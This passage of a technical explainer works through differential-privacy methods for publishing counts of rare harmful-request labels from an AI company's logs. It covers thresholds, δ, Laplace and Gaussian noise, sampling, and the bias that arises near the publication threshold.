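With δ = 0, π(1) can be at most e^ε times zero, which is zero. By the same step, π(2), π(3) and every later value are also zero, so the rule could never publish any label, even one that a million users share.

Even a tiny δ avoids this problem by allowing π(1) to equal δ. Each further user can then multiply the chance of publication by e^ε. With ε = 0.5, ten more users can raise the chance 148-fold, so even a δ of one in several million allows the company to publish labels with a few dozen users. Desfontaines and colleagues used the inequality to find the rule that publishes as much as possible. *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (Harrison and Manurangsi, 2026) extended this work to a related definition of privacy.

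A publisher who insists on δ = 0 has to include labels that may not occur in the log. The algorithm in Kerschbaum, Lee and Wu's *Optimal Pure Differentially Private Sparse Histograms in Near-Linear Deterministic Time* (2025) starts much like the 2009 algorithm, with noise and a threshold. It then adds labels at random from a fixed list of all possible labels until the publication has as many entries as there are users. Finally, it draws fresh noise for every count. The added labels hide whether a rare label came from a real user.

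For the company in the example, this would mean publishing 50,000 entries, most of them for harms that nobody had asked about. Readers could trust the large counts, but they would learn very little from a small count next to "poisoning a reservoir". False entries may be harmless in some statistics, but in a list of harms they could cause needless alarm. Accepting a δ of one in several million seems better.

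### The ZEALOUS analysis

Götz and colleagues independently developed essentially the same method and called it ZEALOUS. They also examined two other ways to protect a search log and found problems with both.

K-anonymity requires each person's published history to look the same as those of at least k − 1 other people. A simple version for search logs drops every query that fewer than k accounts made. Götz and colleagues object that an attacker can open many accounts. The coach could open 29 and ask from each how to conceal weight loss from a team doctor. If the company publishes every label that at least 30 accounts have, the label for that request appears only if somebody else asked too. With the noisy threshold, the label has a 30% chance of appearing if nobody else asked and a 50% chance if the rower did, so the coach cannot be sure either way.

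The other was differential privacy with δ = 0. Götz and colleagues proved that, if the set of possible items is large enough, any such algorithm with even a small chance of publishing frequent items makes more errors overall than one that publishes nothing. In their example, a million users make pairs of consecutive queries, and there are 5.3 × 10³⁵ possible pairs. Suppose an algorithm with ε = 1 publishes a pair 1% of the time when 50 users have made it. Removing those 50 users one by one can reduce that chance by a factor of at most e⁵⁰, so the algorithm must publish each pair that nobody made with a probability of at least 2 × 10⁻²⁴. Across all possible pairs, this adds up to about a trillion false entries.

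This result does not rule out δ = 0 for a short list of harms the company wrote in advance. It also weakens for very common items, because the factor grows with every additional user. Balcer and Vadhan's methods with δ = 0 give accurate counts for items whose count is at least roughly the logarithm of the number of possible items, divided by ε. The problem is most serious for rare items from a huge set, such as labels a language model writes freely.

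Unlike the 2009 algorithm, ZEALOUS counts each user at most once per item and publishes the noisy count that it compared with the threshold instead of drawing fresh noise. It also applies an additional threshold τ to the exact counts before adding noise. With τ = 5, an item that only four users share can never appear. But an item with exactly five users would be dropped if one of them left, so the noisy threshold still has to hide that difference. With τ = 1, the additional threshold has no effect.

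Götz and colleagues also prove a different guarantee, called probabilistic differential privacy. For each log, the possible publications fall into a good set and a bad set. The chance of a publication from the bad set must be at most δ. Changing any one user's data must change the probability of each good publication by at most a factor of e^ε in either direction. The same bad set has to cover all users, so this δ limits the chance that anybody's privacy fails.

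The δ of Korolova and colleagues applies to one user at a time. In the example with 50,000 users, up to 50,000 labels could be unique, and each has a one-in-four-million chance of appearing. The probabilistic δ covers all of these labels together, so it is about 1.3% with the same noise and threshold. Götz and colleagues set δ to 0.001 in their experiments with 500,000 users. That is fairly strict as a limit for all users together, but it would allow 500 exposures on average if it applied to each user separately.

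*Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the same name for a different version, in which the bad publications can differ for each pair of neighbouring logs, so δ does not have to cover all users at once.

Götz and colleagues call their guarantee much stronger than ordinary (ε, δ)-differential privacy, and in a formal sense it is. Any algorithm that satisfies it also satisfies the ordinary definition with the same parameters, because the bad publications add at most δ to any probability and the good ones stay within the factor e^ε. The reverse does not hold, as they show with an algorithm that publishes a random search history, chosen from all possible histories except the first user's real one. Readers then know for certain that the published history is not the first user's. Every possible publication is therefore bad, yet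 the ordinary δ is only about 1 divided by the number of possible histories. The example shows that the definitions differ, but ruling out one history among billions reveals almost nothing about the user.

Probabilistic differential privacy also has a weakness, which Sebastian Meiser demonstrated in 2018. *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (2025) explains that merging two results into one can break the guarantee. Suppose that e^ε is 2 and δ is 1%. Result A has a probability of 1% with a user's data and 0% without it, while result B has probabilities of 40% and 20%. Only A exceeds the permitted ratio of 2, and its probability is within the permitted 1%. If the publisher reports A and B as the same result, the probabilities become 41% and 20%. Their ratio is 2.05, so a result that exceeds the permitted ratio now occurs 41% of the time with the user's data.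 Ordinary (ε, δ)-differential privacy still holds, since 41% is exactly 2 × 20% + 1%.

Under the ordinary definition, a company can safely round its counts, merge similar labels or correct for classifier errors after adding the noise. *Information Leakage Envelopes* (2026) describes the probabilistic version as arguably more intuitive but rarely used in practice. To tell the public about the risk to all its users together, the company can keep the ordinary definition and multiply δ by the number of users, which gives the same 1.3% in the example.

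## Choosing the noise and the threshold

The privacy that the 2009 algorithm gives users depends on its settings. In practice, a company first decides how much privacy to promise and how many labels to count per user, then calculates the noise scale b and the threshold K needed to keep that promise.

### Solving for the two settings

Selecting the labels costs a privacy loss of ε = d/b, so the smallest noise scale that meets a chosen ε is

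b = d/ε.

Putting this into δ = (d/2) · exp((d − K)/b) and solving for K gives

K = d + (d/ε) · ln(d / (2δ)).

The first d allows for a user who enters the same query d times. The second term makes noise unlikely to lift such a query over the threshold. Korolova and colleagues calculated K for e^ε = 10 (ε of about 2.3) and δ = 10⁻⁵. The last column uses the same formula with stricter settings.

| User cap d | K for ε ≈ 2.3, δ = 10⁻⁵ | K for ε = 1, δ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
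|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.70 | 23.3 |
| 5 | 31.99 | 125 |
| 20 | 140 | 527 |
| 80 | 608 | 2,217 |

Making δ smaller raises K only slightly, because K depends only on the logarithm of δ. With d = 1 and ε = 1, making δ ten times smaller raises K by 2.3, while halving ε nearly doubles K, from 23.3 to 45.7. A company can therefore use a much smaller δ than the 10⁻⁵ in the 2009 table, which would be too large for a log with 100,000 users or more.

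The company can announce both b and K in advance, because neither depends on what is in the log. It must not adjust them later. If it lowered K after seeing that an interesting label had just missed the threshold, the choice of K would reveal something about the users behind that label.

### The standing example

From here on, the examples assume that the company counts one label per user (d = 1) and selects labels with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Then b = 1 and K is about 23.3.

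The rower's label, with its count of 1, now has a one-in-ten-billion chance of appearing. Even if each of the 50,000 users had a unique label, the chance that any of those labels appeared would be at most one in 200,000. For a service with 900 million users, that bound would be 9%, so a company of that size might want an even smaller δ. At δ = 10⁻¹², K would be 27.9.

The company also has to publish the counts. If it draws fresh noise with b_q = 1, publishing them adds another 1 to the privacy loss, for a total ε of 2. About 95% of the published counts will then be within 3 of the true count.

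It could instead divide the same total into 1.5 for selection and 0.5 for the counts. This would lower K to 15.9, but the published counts would be within 6 of the truth instead of 3. This may be a good trade for rare harms, since outsiders may care more about learning that a harm occurs at all than about whether 20 or 25 people requested it.

### Why a higher user cap rarely helps

With a cap of 1, the company ignores all but one of a user's labels. A cap of 20 keeps up to 20 of them, but raises K to about 527. The company can lower K slightly, to 508, by counting each user at most once per label.

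Suppose every user has 20 different labels. With a cap of 1, the company keeps one label per user at random, so a label needs about 467 users for its expected count to reach the threshold of 23.3. With a cap of 20, the company keeps every label, but a label needs 508 users to reach the higher threshold. The higher cap therefore doesn't help even in this favourable case. If most users have only one label, the higher cap is much worse, because a label needs 508 users instead of 23.

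The 2009 experiments show a similar effect in real data. Korolova and colleagues applied the algorithm to one week of a major search engine's log from October 2007. With d = 1, it published about 0.75% of the distinct queries, and this share fell as d rose. The published queries' share of total search volume rose at first, to a peak of about 34% near d = 20. Someone improving a search engine might prefer the larger volume, but a list of rare harms should contain as many distinct labels as possible, which favours a low cap.

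### When no threshold is needed

If the list of harms is fixed and public, the company can publish every noisy count, zeros included, so it needs no threshold and δ is zero. Balcer and Vadhan stress that the list must not depend on the data. The company could take the list from its published usage policy, but not from the log it is about to count.

Suppose that 15 users asked how to tamper with a medical device. If this harm is on a fixed list, the company can publish its count with b = 1 and a total ε of 1, and the published figure will be within 3 of the true one 95% of the time. If the label comes from the log instead, the noisy count has to pass the threshold of 23.3, which has about a one in 8,300 chance of happening with 15 users. The company would almost certainly publish nothing about this harm, and the total ε would be 2.

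In a fixed list, about half of the labels that nobody triggered will have a negative count. Korolova and colleagues point out that a publisher can replace negative counts with zero without weakening the guarantee, but this introduces a bias. With b = 1, each label that nobody triggered would then show 0.5 on average, so twenty of them would appear to represent about ten users. Publishing the negative counts avoids this bias.

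A longer list is also more likely to contain a large error. Balcer and Vadhan distinguish the error of a single count, which does not depend on the length of the list, from the largest error on the list, which grows with the logarithm of its length. With b = 1, the count for any one harm has a 95% chance of being within 3 of the true count. On a list of 1,000 harms, the margin has to be about 10 for there to be a 95% chance that every count falls within it.

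A company with a very long list can add noise to the count for every label and then safely drop the small noisy counts. With 10,000 labels and b = 1, a cut-off of 13.1 would let through an average of only 0.01 labels that nobody had triggered. This cut-off is well below 23.3, and δ is still zero. The cut-off would not have to reach 23.3 until the list had about 270 million labels. Any fixed list that people could write by hand therefore shows rarer harms than the threshold method does.

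The company could also combine the two methods by publishing all the counts on a fixed list and using the threshold for labels outside it. If each user contributes only one item in total, nobody affects both parts, so the guarantee stays at ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The company needs a rule for which label to keep when a user has both a listed and an unlisted one. Always keeping the unlisted label would give unforeseen harms the best chance of appearing, but it would lower the counts on the fixed list.

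### Letting labels come from the data with δ = 0

When a language model writes the labels, there are too many possible labels to add noise to each one. Kerschbaum and colleagues give the example of web addresses of up to 20 characters, which number more than 10³⁶. But all unused labels have the same chance of passing the threshold, so a program can draw at random how many of them pass and then choose that many. Cormode and colleagues proposed this shortcut in 2012. Balcer and Vadhan later developed a version that keeps the n largest noisy counts, where n is the number of users, and runs on real computers without leaking information through its running time.

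These methods achieve δ = 0, but they still need a high cut-off when the set of possible labels is large. With 10³⁶ possible labels and b = 1, the cut-off must be about 87 to let through an average of 0.01 false entries, which is nearly four times the threshold in the standing example. A lower cut-off would show rarer harms but would mix them with labels that never occurred. The method of Kerschbaum and colleagues, which fills up the publication with random labels, has the same weakness. Its largest error also grows with the logarithm of the number of possible labels, although it runs much faster than Balcer and Vadhan's method.

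### Why small counts are always inaccurate

Perhaps a cleverer method could publish a short list and still report small counts accurately. Balcer and Vadhan proved that none can. Suppose that a method satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, never publishes more than n′ entries, and reports each count to within a with probability at least 1 − β, where β is at most ½ and an unpublished label counts as zero. If there are |X| possible labels and n users, then

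a ≥ ½ · min{ (1/(2ε)) · ln(|X| / (16βn′)) − 1, (1/ε) · ln(ε/(4δ)) − 1, n }.

With ε = 1, δ = 10⁻¹⁰, β = 5%, 10³⁶ possible labels, and at most 50,000 entries from 50,000 users, the second term is the smallest, and a must be at least 10.3. On a fixed list with the same ε, the error is at most 3 with the same probability.

To see why, suppose a method reported every count to within 10 at least 95% of the time. A label with 20 users would then appear with a count of 10 or more at least 95% of the time. Removing one user can divide that probability by at most e, apart from a small allowance for δ. After all 20 users are removed, the label would still appear about twice in a billion publications, although nobody has it. The same is true of every other possible label, so the average publication would contain about 2 × 10²⁷ false entries. A larger δ would let the probability fall to zero after fewer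 removals, which is why the bound depends on δ as well as the number of labels.

The 2009 method falls short of this limit by a small factor. In the standing example, a label with 25 users is missing from about 9% of publications, and when it is missing, its error is 25. Better methods could reduce errors of this size, but not below about 10 if the total ε is 1.

The bound applies only to publications with few entries. Balcer and Vadhan avoid it by publishing a compact formula from which anyone can calculate a noisy count for any label. The company adds noise to the counts of the labels that occur, then picks a random formula that reproduces those noisy counts and gives similar-looking noise for every other label. The errors are as small as with a fixed list of labels, and δ = 0. A researcher who already suspected that people were asking how to tamper with a medical device could look up that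 exact label. But as Kerschbaum and colleagues note, a reader who wanted to find all the common labels would have to look up every possible one, so the formula is little use for discovering harms that nobody had thought of.

### Gaussian noise for users with many labels

If the company wants to count many labels per user, it should use Gaussian noise instead of Laplace noise. With Laplace noise, a cap of 20 labels per user needs 20 times as much noise as a cap of 1. Gaussian noise scales with the square root of the sum of the squared changes that one user can make to the counts. If a user can change 20 counts by 1 each, this is √20, so the cap of 20 needs only about 4.5 times as much noise as a cap of 1.

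Karrer and colleagues analyse a version that counts each user at most once per label. They quote an earlier result in which δ is the sum of two parts:

δ₁ = Φ(√d/(2σ) − εσ/√d) − e^ε · Φ(−√d/(2σ) − εσ/√d)

δ₂ = 1 − Φ((K − 1)/σ)^d.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The first part is the δ that Gaussian noise needs even for a fixed list, because its privacy loss has no strict upper limit. The second part is the probability that at least one of d unique labels passes the threshold.

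The formulas give these thresholds for ε = 1 and a total δ of 10⁻¹⁰, split evenly between the two parts. For the Laplace figures, each user is also counted once per label.

| User cap d | Laplace threshold | Gaussian σ | Gaussian threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3 | 6.0 | 40 |
| 3 | 71 | 10.4 | 70 |
| 20 | 508 | 26.7 | 186 |

Laplace noise is better for one or two labels per user, and Gaussian noise is better for three or more. Karrer and colleagues also show that adding the two parts overstates δ, and they derive the exact value. Using it could lower the threshold in the last row by at most about six users.

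Even with Gaussian noise, a cap of 20 helps only if the people who make a rare request also have many other labels. Suppose each user with a given label has eight labels in total. With a cap of 1 and a random choice of which label to count, that label needs about 186 users to reach 23.3 on average, which is the Gaussian threshold for a cap of 20. Few users are likely to make eight different kinds of harmful request in a month, so the standing example keeps d = 1.

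The Gaussian version has an optional second cut-off on the exact counts, because some privacy laws could be read as banning statistics about very small groups. If the law required at least 10 users, the threshold on the noisy counts would have to rise by 9, since the smallest exact count that could appear would be 10 instead of 1.

### Publishing as many labels as possible

Laplace noise with a threshold is only one way to decide whether a label appears. For one label per user, the rule that Desfontaines and colleagues found gives a label with n users the highest possible probability π(n) of appearing. Besides the limit on how fast this probability can rise with each extra user, the rule has to respect a limit on how fast the chance of being left out can fall. It starts from π(0) = 0 and always takes the largest step that both limits allow:

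π(n) = min{ e^ε · π(n − 1) + δ, 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − π(n − 1) − δ), 1 }.

For the standing example, this gives:

| Users with the label | Chance of appearing, Laplace noise | Chance of appearing, best rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| 23 | 36% | 57% |
| 24 | 74% | 84% |

The improvement amounts to about half a user, so the 2009 method is close to the best possible for d = 1. A company would lose little by keeping that simpler method.

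The best rule also determines only whether a label appears. It produces no noisy count the company could reuse, so publishing a count always adds privacy loss. Harrison and Manurangsi study this trade-off under Rényi differential privacy, a related definition that limits a kind of average of the privacy loss and gives a tighter bound on the total loss across many releases. They find that under this definition, no method based on adding noise to the count can match the best rule's publication probabilities with equally strong privacy, and they attribute the difference to releasing the count.

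Once users can contribute two items, there may be no single best rule. Suppose one user has two labels that nobody else has. The best rule for this log publishes both labels together with probability δ. Any rule that does this must behave similarly on neighbouring logs, so if three items carry the first label and one carries the second, it can publish at most 3δ labels on average. On that log, with ε = 1, a rule that ignored the second label could publish the first with probability 3.7δ. Each rule is better on one of the logs, so neither is best overall.

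Harrison and Manurangsi therefore offer a practical rule called SNAPS for users with many items. They used it in place of Gaussian noise in two existing methods and tested both on six collections of text, including Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. With up to 100 words per user, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the methods published 13% to 24% more distinct words when they used SNAPS.

### Moving weight from common labels to rare ones

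A user's limited influence can also be divided unevenly among their labels. Suppose one user asked for phishing emails and for ways to tamper with a medical device. The phishing label will pass the threshold without this user, so it would be better to put more of the user's weight on the rarer device-tampering label.

*DP-SIPS* (2023) does this in rounds. It publishes the most common items first and removes them from every user's set, so the remaining items receive more weight in the next round. The removal causes no additional privacy loss because it depends only on what earlier rounds published, but the rounds must split the total ε and δ.

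*Scalable Private Partition Selection via Adaptive Weighting* (Chen, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that moves weight between items within a single round. Each user first spreads a small amount of weight evenly over their items. The algorithm then trims the weight on items far above the threshold and returns the excess to the users who supplied it, who pass part of it on to their items. Users with very few or very many items do not take part in this exchange.

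This exchange makes each user's weights depend on other people's items, which would normally be unsafe. But Chen and colleagues prove that no user can shift the weights by more than the noise can hide, and that the algorithm needs the same noise and threshold as equal weighting. No item becomes much less likely to appear. With one of the settings they allow, any item that equal weighting would publish less than 97.7% of the time is at least as likely to appear as before, and every other item still appears at least 97.7% of the time. In their experiments, on up to 800 billion user-item pairs, a two-round version published more items than any other method that can run on many computers at once.

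With both methods, a label's total weight no longer equals the number of people who have it, so a company publishing a list of harms has to count users separately and add fresh noise. The methods are most useful when each person has dozens of items, such as the words in their posts. In the standing example, each user contributes only one label, so there is no weight to move between labels.

### Sampling users instead of adding noise

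The uncertainty that protects users can also come from sampling. In *Sample and Threshold Differential Privacy*, Bharadwaj and Cormode (2021) include each user at random with a small probability, count the labels in the sample, and drop every label below a threshold, without adding noise to the counts. A reader who sees 30 sampled users with a label can't tell whether 300 or 301 people had it in the full log. Here δ covers the small chance that the sample includes an unusually large share of a label's users.

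In their worked example with ε = 1, sampling about 10% of users and dropping labels with fewer than 20 sampled users gives a δ below 10⁻⁸. A label then needs about 200 users in the full log to have an even chance of being published. For the δ of 10⁻¹⁰ in the standing example, their formula gives a threshold of 25 sampled users, so a label needs about 240 users in the log for the same chance. With Laplace noise, it needs only about 23.

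Sampling also makes the estimates less accurate. If 1,000 users have a label, the estimate scaled up from the sample has a standard deviation of about 90 users, compared with 1.4 for Laplace noise with b = 1. Sampling makes more sense for a company that can afford to label only a tenth of its users' conversations, or one whose data stays on users' own devices. Such a company would have the sampling error anyway, so it would gain the privacy with almost no other drawback.

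Such a company has to keep the exact size of its sample secret. Suppose it announces a sample of 5,000 users and publishes a count for every label that passes the threshold, including "nothing harmful". If the counts add up to 4,999, readers know that one person in the sample had a suppressed label. Bharadwaj and Cormode avoid this by deciding separately for each user whether to include them, so the sample size is random.

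### Hiding rare events altogether

All the methods so far try to publish as many rare labels as privacy allows. *AlignDP* (Gaikwad, 2025) deliberately withholds them from language model logs, to stop outsiders from using the data to copy or retrain a model. It treats a category as rare if it makes up less than a fixed share of events, and publishes no separate figure for it. For more common categories, it randomises each user's record before collecting it and then corrects the totals for the randomness.

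Gaikwad tested the idea in a small simulation with 1,000 users and 20 categories. Four categories each made up 0.25% of events, below the 1% cut-off. The system hid these four and estimated the frequencies of the others with small errors.

At the small scale of the simulation, the paper's formula does not support its description of the protection for rare events as practically equal to ε = 0. The formula limits the chance of telling one rare category from another to exp(−2n(α − μ)²), where n is the number of users, α is the cut-off and μ is the category's true share. For the simulation, this limit is 89%, which is very weak. Lowering it to 10⁻¹⁰ would take about 205,000 users. The rare categories must also be identified in advance. If the system identified them from the log, one user could move a category across the cut-off, and no noise would hide the change.

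Gaikwad acknowledges that a fixed cut-off would have to adapt to real data, and that the system would need to distinguish sensitive events from merely uncommon ones. For public reporting of harms, the cut-off itself is the larger problem. In a log with one event from each of a million users, a 1% cut-off would hide any harm that fewer than 10,000 people had asked about.

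## How entries near the threshold mislead

Once the company has announced the noise scale and the threshold K, anyone can calculate how a published list of harms distorts the underlying log. The distortion is worst for harms whose true count is close to K. Some appear with inflated counts, and others are left out even though people made the request. The same harm can be listed with an inflated count one week and left out the next.

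### The chance that an entry appears

Suppose c users have a label. The entry appears if c plus the noise exceeds K, so the noise has to exceed K − c. If c is below K, this happens with probability

½ · exp(−(K − c)/b).

If c is above K, the entry goes missing only if negative noise pulls it down by at least c − K. The entry therefore appears with probability

1 − ½ · exp(−(c − K)/b).

At c = K, both formulas give 50%. The table applies them to the standing example and to a setting that Korolova and colleagues chose for a search log, with up to 20 queries per user.

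| Users (K = 23.3, b = 1) | Chance of appearing | Searches (K = 140, b = 8.69) | Chance of appearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.012% | 100 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 1.8% | 110 | 1.6% |
| 21 | 4.9% | 120 | 5.0% |
| 22 | 13% | 130 | 16% |
| 23 | 36% | 140 | 50% |
| 24 | 74% | 150 | 84% |
| 25 | 91% | 160 | 95% |
| 26 | 97% | 170 | 98.4% |
| 30 | 99.94% | 180 | 99.5% |

An entry's chance of being published always rises from 5% to 95% as its true count goes from K − 2.3b to K + 2.3b, where 2.3 is roughly the natural logarithm of 10. This range is about 5 users wide in the standing example and 40 searches wide in the 2009 setting.

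Korolova and colleagues describe queries with a count above 170 as virtually certain to appear and those below 110 as virtually certain not to. This is fair for a single query, but a search log contains far more rare queries than common ones. If 10,000 queries each had a count of 110 and 100 queries each had a count of 150, about 158 of the first group and 84 of the second would appear, so the published list would contain more of the rarer queries.

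### Publishing the count that passed the threshold

The company already has a noisy count for every label that passes, so the simplest choice is to publish it. ZEALOUS does this, and so does the version of the 2009 method that Balcer and Vadhan describe. The published counts are too high on average because the company leaves out any label whose count noise pushed below K.

Take a label whose true count is below K. It appears only if the noise exceeds K − c. The upper tail of the Laplace distribution shrinks by the same factor with every step, so noise that has got past K − c goes on to exceed it by an amount that averages b, however large K − c was. For every c below K, the expected published value is therefore

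K + b.

In the 2009 setting, this average published count is 148.7. A query with a true count of 120 appears 5% of the time, and when it does, its published count is 24% too high on average. A query with a true count of 20 almost never appears, but when it does, its published count also averages 148.7. In the standing example, the average is 24.3, whether the label has 20 users or one.

The published number therefore gives no information about how far below K the true count is. The label's appearance is more informative, because in the standing example a label whose true count is below K becomes 2.7 times as likely to appear with each additional user.

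For a true count above K, let t = c − K. The label now appears whenever the noise is greater than −t. Laplace noise averages zero over all draws, so the draws below −t, which the threshold removes, must balance the draws that remain. The removed draws contribute −½ · e^(−t/b) · (t + b) to the average, and the remaining ones contribute the same amount with a plus sign. Dividing by the chance of appearing gives the average overstatement:

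½ · e^(−t/b) · (t + b) / (1 − ½ · e^(−t/b)).

This falls quickly as the true count rises. In the 2009 setting, it is 8.7 for a true count of 140, 3.5 for 150, 1.5 for 160 and 0.6 for 170. In the standing example, it is 0.6 for 24 users and 0.1 for 26.

A reader can rule out a true count below K only if the published value is well above K. For any true count below K, 95% of the published values lie between K and K + 3b. In the standing example, a published 25 would be an ordinary result for a label with 20 users whose noisy count happened to pass the threshold. In the 2009 setting, any published value from 140 to 166 would likewise be an ordinary result for a label with a true count below K.

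The usual confidence bounds also fail near the threshold. *Free Gap Information from the Differentially Private Sparse Vector and Noisy Max* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2019) derives a lower bound for a count that has passed a threshold when noise is added to both. With a fixed threshold, the equivalent bound is the published value minus 2.3b, because the noise exceeds 2.3b only 5% of the time.

But that 5% is a share of all draws, including those that leave the label out. Suppose 1,000 labels in the standing example have 20 users each. About 18 of them are published, all with values above 23.3, so their lower bounds are all above 21 and therefore wrong. The bound fails for every published label, even though these failures are only 1.8% of the 1,000 labels and so within the 5% limit.

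The US Census Bureau faced the same bias when it published 2020 population counts for about 1,500 detailed racial and ethnic groups. Haney, Berghel and colleagues (2025), in *SafeTab-P*, describe the algorithm, which adds Gaussian noise to the count of every possible group in every area. For small areas such as counties, it then drops the low noisy counts. Privacy does not require this threshold, because the list of groups is public. The Bureau added it so that noise would not make groups seem to exist where they had no members. If T is the threshold, n the true size of a group and σ the standard deviation of the noise, the average overstatement of the counts that remain is

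σ · φ((T − n)/σ) / (1 − Φ((T − n)/σ)),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

For detailed groups in a county, σ is about 5.6, and a noisy count must reach 22 to be published. A group of 11 people has about a 3% chance of appearing, and when it does, its published count averages about 24. A group of 22 people averages about 26 when it appears. With Gaussian noise, the published number depends slightly on the true count, but too little to help a reader tell these groups apart.

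The U.S. Census Bureau's *Data Quality for Detailed Race and Ethnicity Groups* (2023) gives a margin of error of ±11 for such counts, and fewer than 5% of all counts fall outside the target margins. But every group of 10 or fewer people that passes the threshold falls outside its margin, because its published count is at least 22 and therefore too high by at least 12.

### What a missing entry means

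Readers are likely to take a missing entry for a zero. Balcer and Vadhan also treat unpublished counts as zero when they measure errors, and they guarantee a small error for a single count only if its true value is large enough to pass the threshold. Boninsegna and Silvestri (2024) note in *Differentially Private Release of Hierarchical Origin/Destination Data with a TopDown Approach* that thresholding biases estimates but adds no false entries. They also mention a sampling method by Cormode and colleagues that avoids the bias but has larger errors on average.

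Treating missing entries as zero turns an overestimate into an underestimate. Suppose exactly 20 users make a given type of request every week, and the company publishes the noisy count only when it passes the threshold. The entry appears in 1.8% of weeks, with an average value of 24.3. If a reader fills in the other weeks with zeros, the long-run average is 0.4 users a week instead of 20.

For counts above K, multiplying the chance of appearing by the average published value shows that this reading understates the truth by

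½ · e^(−t/b) · (K − b)

on average. A harm with a steady 24 users would seem to have 18.3, even though the numbers that appear for it are slightly too high.

Instead of zero, a reader could fill in half the threshold, which is about 12 in the standing example. *Privacy and Bias Analysis of Disclosure Avoidance Systems* (2023) analyses a related method whose bias depends on how far each true count lies from half the threshold. Twelve would be a reasonable guess if the true counts of missing labels were spread evenly between 0 and 23 users. But a list of harms also leaves out every request that nobody made, and filling in 12 would assign 12 users to each one.

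An upper limit is safer than a single guess. A label with a count above K goes missing with probability ½ · exp(−(c − K)/b), which falls to 5% when

c = K + b · ln 10 ≈ K + 2.3b.

If an entry is missing, we can therefore be 95% confident that the count was at most K + 2.3b, which is about 26 users in the standing example and 160 searches in the 2009 setting. For 99% confidence, the limit is K + 3.9b, or about 27 users and 174 searches.

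The limit applies only to users the company counted under this label, not to people who made the request but whom the user cap excluded.

More weeks of data barely lower the 95% upper limit on a missing label's true count. Suppose a label has the same true count every week and is missing from all 52 weekly lists in a year. A label with 24 users would almost certainly have appeared at least once, but the limit is still about 21 users. A harm with a steady 15 users would probably stay off the lists for more than a century.

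One missing entry barely helps a reader judge whether a label has 20 users or none. A label with no users is always missing, and a label with 20 users is missing 98.2% of the time. If the reader thought the two equally likely beforehand, the missing entry raises the probability that the label has no users only from 50% to 50.5%.

Other information can sometimes indicate whether an unpublished entry was absent from the data. The U.S. Census Bureau suppressed 95.5% of the county population counts for detailed groups, and reported that nearly all of these groups had no members in the county concerned. A reader who knows this can reasonably assume that a group missing from the publication probably has no members in that county. The Bureau knew this because it had compared the publication with its own records. Outsiders have no such comparison for a list of harms unless the AI company provides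 one.

Adeleye, Berghel and colleagues (2023), in *Publishing Wikipedia usage data with strong privacy guarantees*, made comparisons of this kind before releasing page-view counts by country. They measured the drop rate, which is the share of non-zero counts that did not appear, both overall and for two subsets: pages above a certain number of views and the 1,000 largest counts. They also measured the spurious rate, which is the share of published entries whose true count was zero.

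The 2009 method's spurious rate is zero, unless a classifier assigned labels by mistake. The drop rate depends on the exact log, so an AI company could not publish it without adding noise. But readers can calculate from K and b how often any given count would be dropped.

### Fresh noise and its price

Korolova and colleagues avoid the upward bias by drawing fresh noise for the published count. In the 2009 setting, a label with a true count of 120 still appears only 5% of the time, but when it does appear, its published count averages 120 instead of 148.7. The fresh count is unbiased no matter how far the true count is below K.

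Some fresh counts will be below the threshold of 23.3. A label with 24 users has a 26% chance of getting one. If a company drops these entries because they look like mistakes, the bias will return, and the published counts for that label will again average 24.6.

In the standing example, fresh noise raises ε from 1 to 2. A company willing to accept ε = 2 could instead use a single draw with b = 0.5, which lowers the threshold from 23.3 to 12.2 at the same δ. A harm with 20 users would then appear almost every time, compared with 1.8% of the time with fresh noise, and its published count would usually be within 1.5 of the truth.

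For revealing rare harms, the single draw makes better use of the same total ε. The upward bias remains, but it mostly affects labels with about 12 users or fewer, which the version with fresh noise would almost never show. Readers would have to know that any value from 12.2 to 13.7 could belong to a label with a much smaller count. Fresh noise makes individual entries easier to interpret, and the examples below still use it.

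A company that has made both draws can also publish their average without any further privacy loss. Ding and colleagues do this in their own method and find that it can cut the mean squared error of simple counts by almost half. The same is true of the 2009 method for labels far above the threshold when b and b_q are equal. Near the threshold, though, the average keeps half of the first draw's bias. For a label with 20 users, the published value would be about 22 on average when the label appeared. The gain is greatest for large counts, where an error of one or two users hardly matters.

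### Why the published weeks are not typical

Fresh noise gives an unbiased count for the week, but that week may have been unusual. If an average of 20 people a week independently make a request, the count will be 15 in some weeks and 26 in others. The entry appears mostly in the high weeks, so its published counts describe those weeks correctly but overstate how common the request usually is.

The table shows how large this effect is in the standing example if weekly counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events.

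| Average users per week | Share of weeks in which the entry appears | Average true count in those weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3% | 24 |
| 20 | 23% | 26 |
| 25 | 62% | 28 |
| 30 | 88% | 31 |

The second harm in the table appears in about 12 weeks of the year. Averaging only those weeks gives about 26 users a week, and treating the other 40 weeks as zeros gives about 6, but the correct average is 20.

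The published counts also make harms look closer in frequency than they are. A harm that averages 30 users a week is twice as common as one that averages 15, but its published counts are only about 29% higher.

How often an entry appears is a better guide to its average number of users than the size of its published counts. A reader who saw an entry in 12 of 52 weekly lists could look up that share in the table and estimate an average of about 20 users a week. This estimate depends on people making the request independently. If a news story or an online forum prompts many people to ask in the same week, an entry could appear 12 times a year with a much lower average.

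### Changes that did not happen

Small differences near the threshold can look like large changes over time. A harm with exactly 23 users every week has a 36% chance of appearing in each weekly list, so it would appear about four times in 12 weeks on average. There is a 46% chance that it switches between present and missing from one week to the next. If it disappeared just after a safety update, people might credit the update, and if it returned a week later, they might think users had found a new way around the safeguards.

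This can happen even when the log does not change. According to Google's *Noise injection*, a help page for the advertising tool Ads Data Hub, two runs on the same data can drop different rows because the tool compares a noisy user count with its minimum. In the running example, if a label has 23 users, there is a 46% chance that one of two runs would publish it and the other would not.

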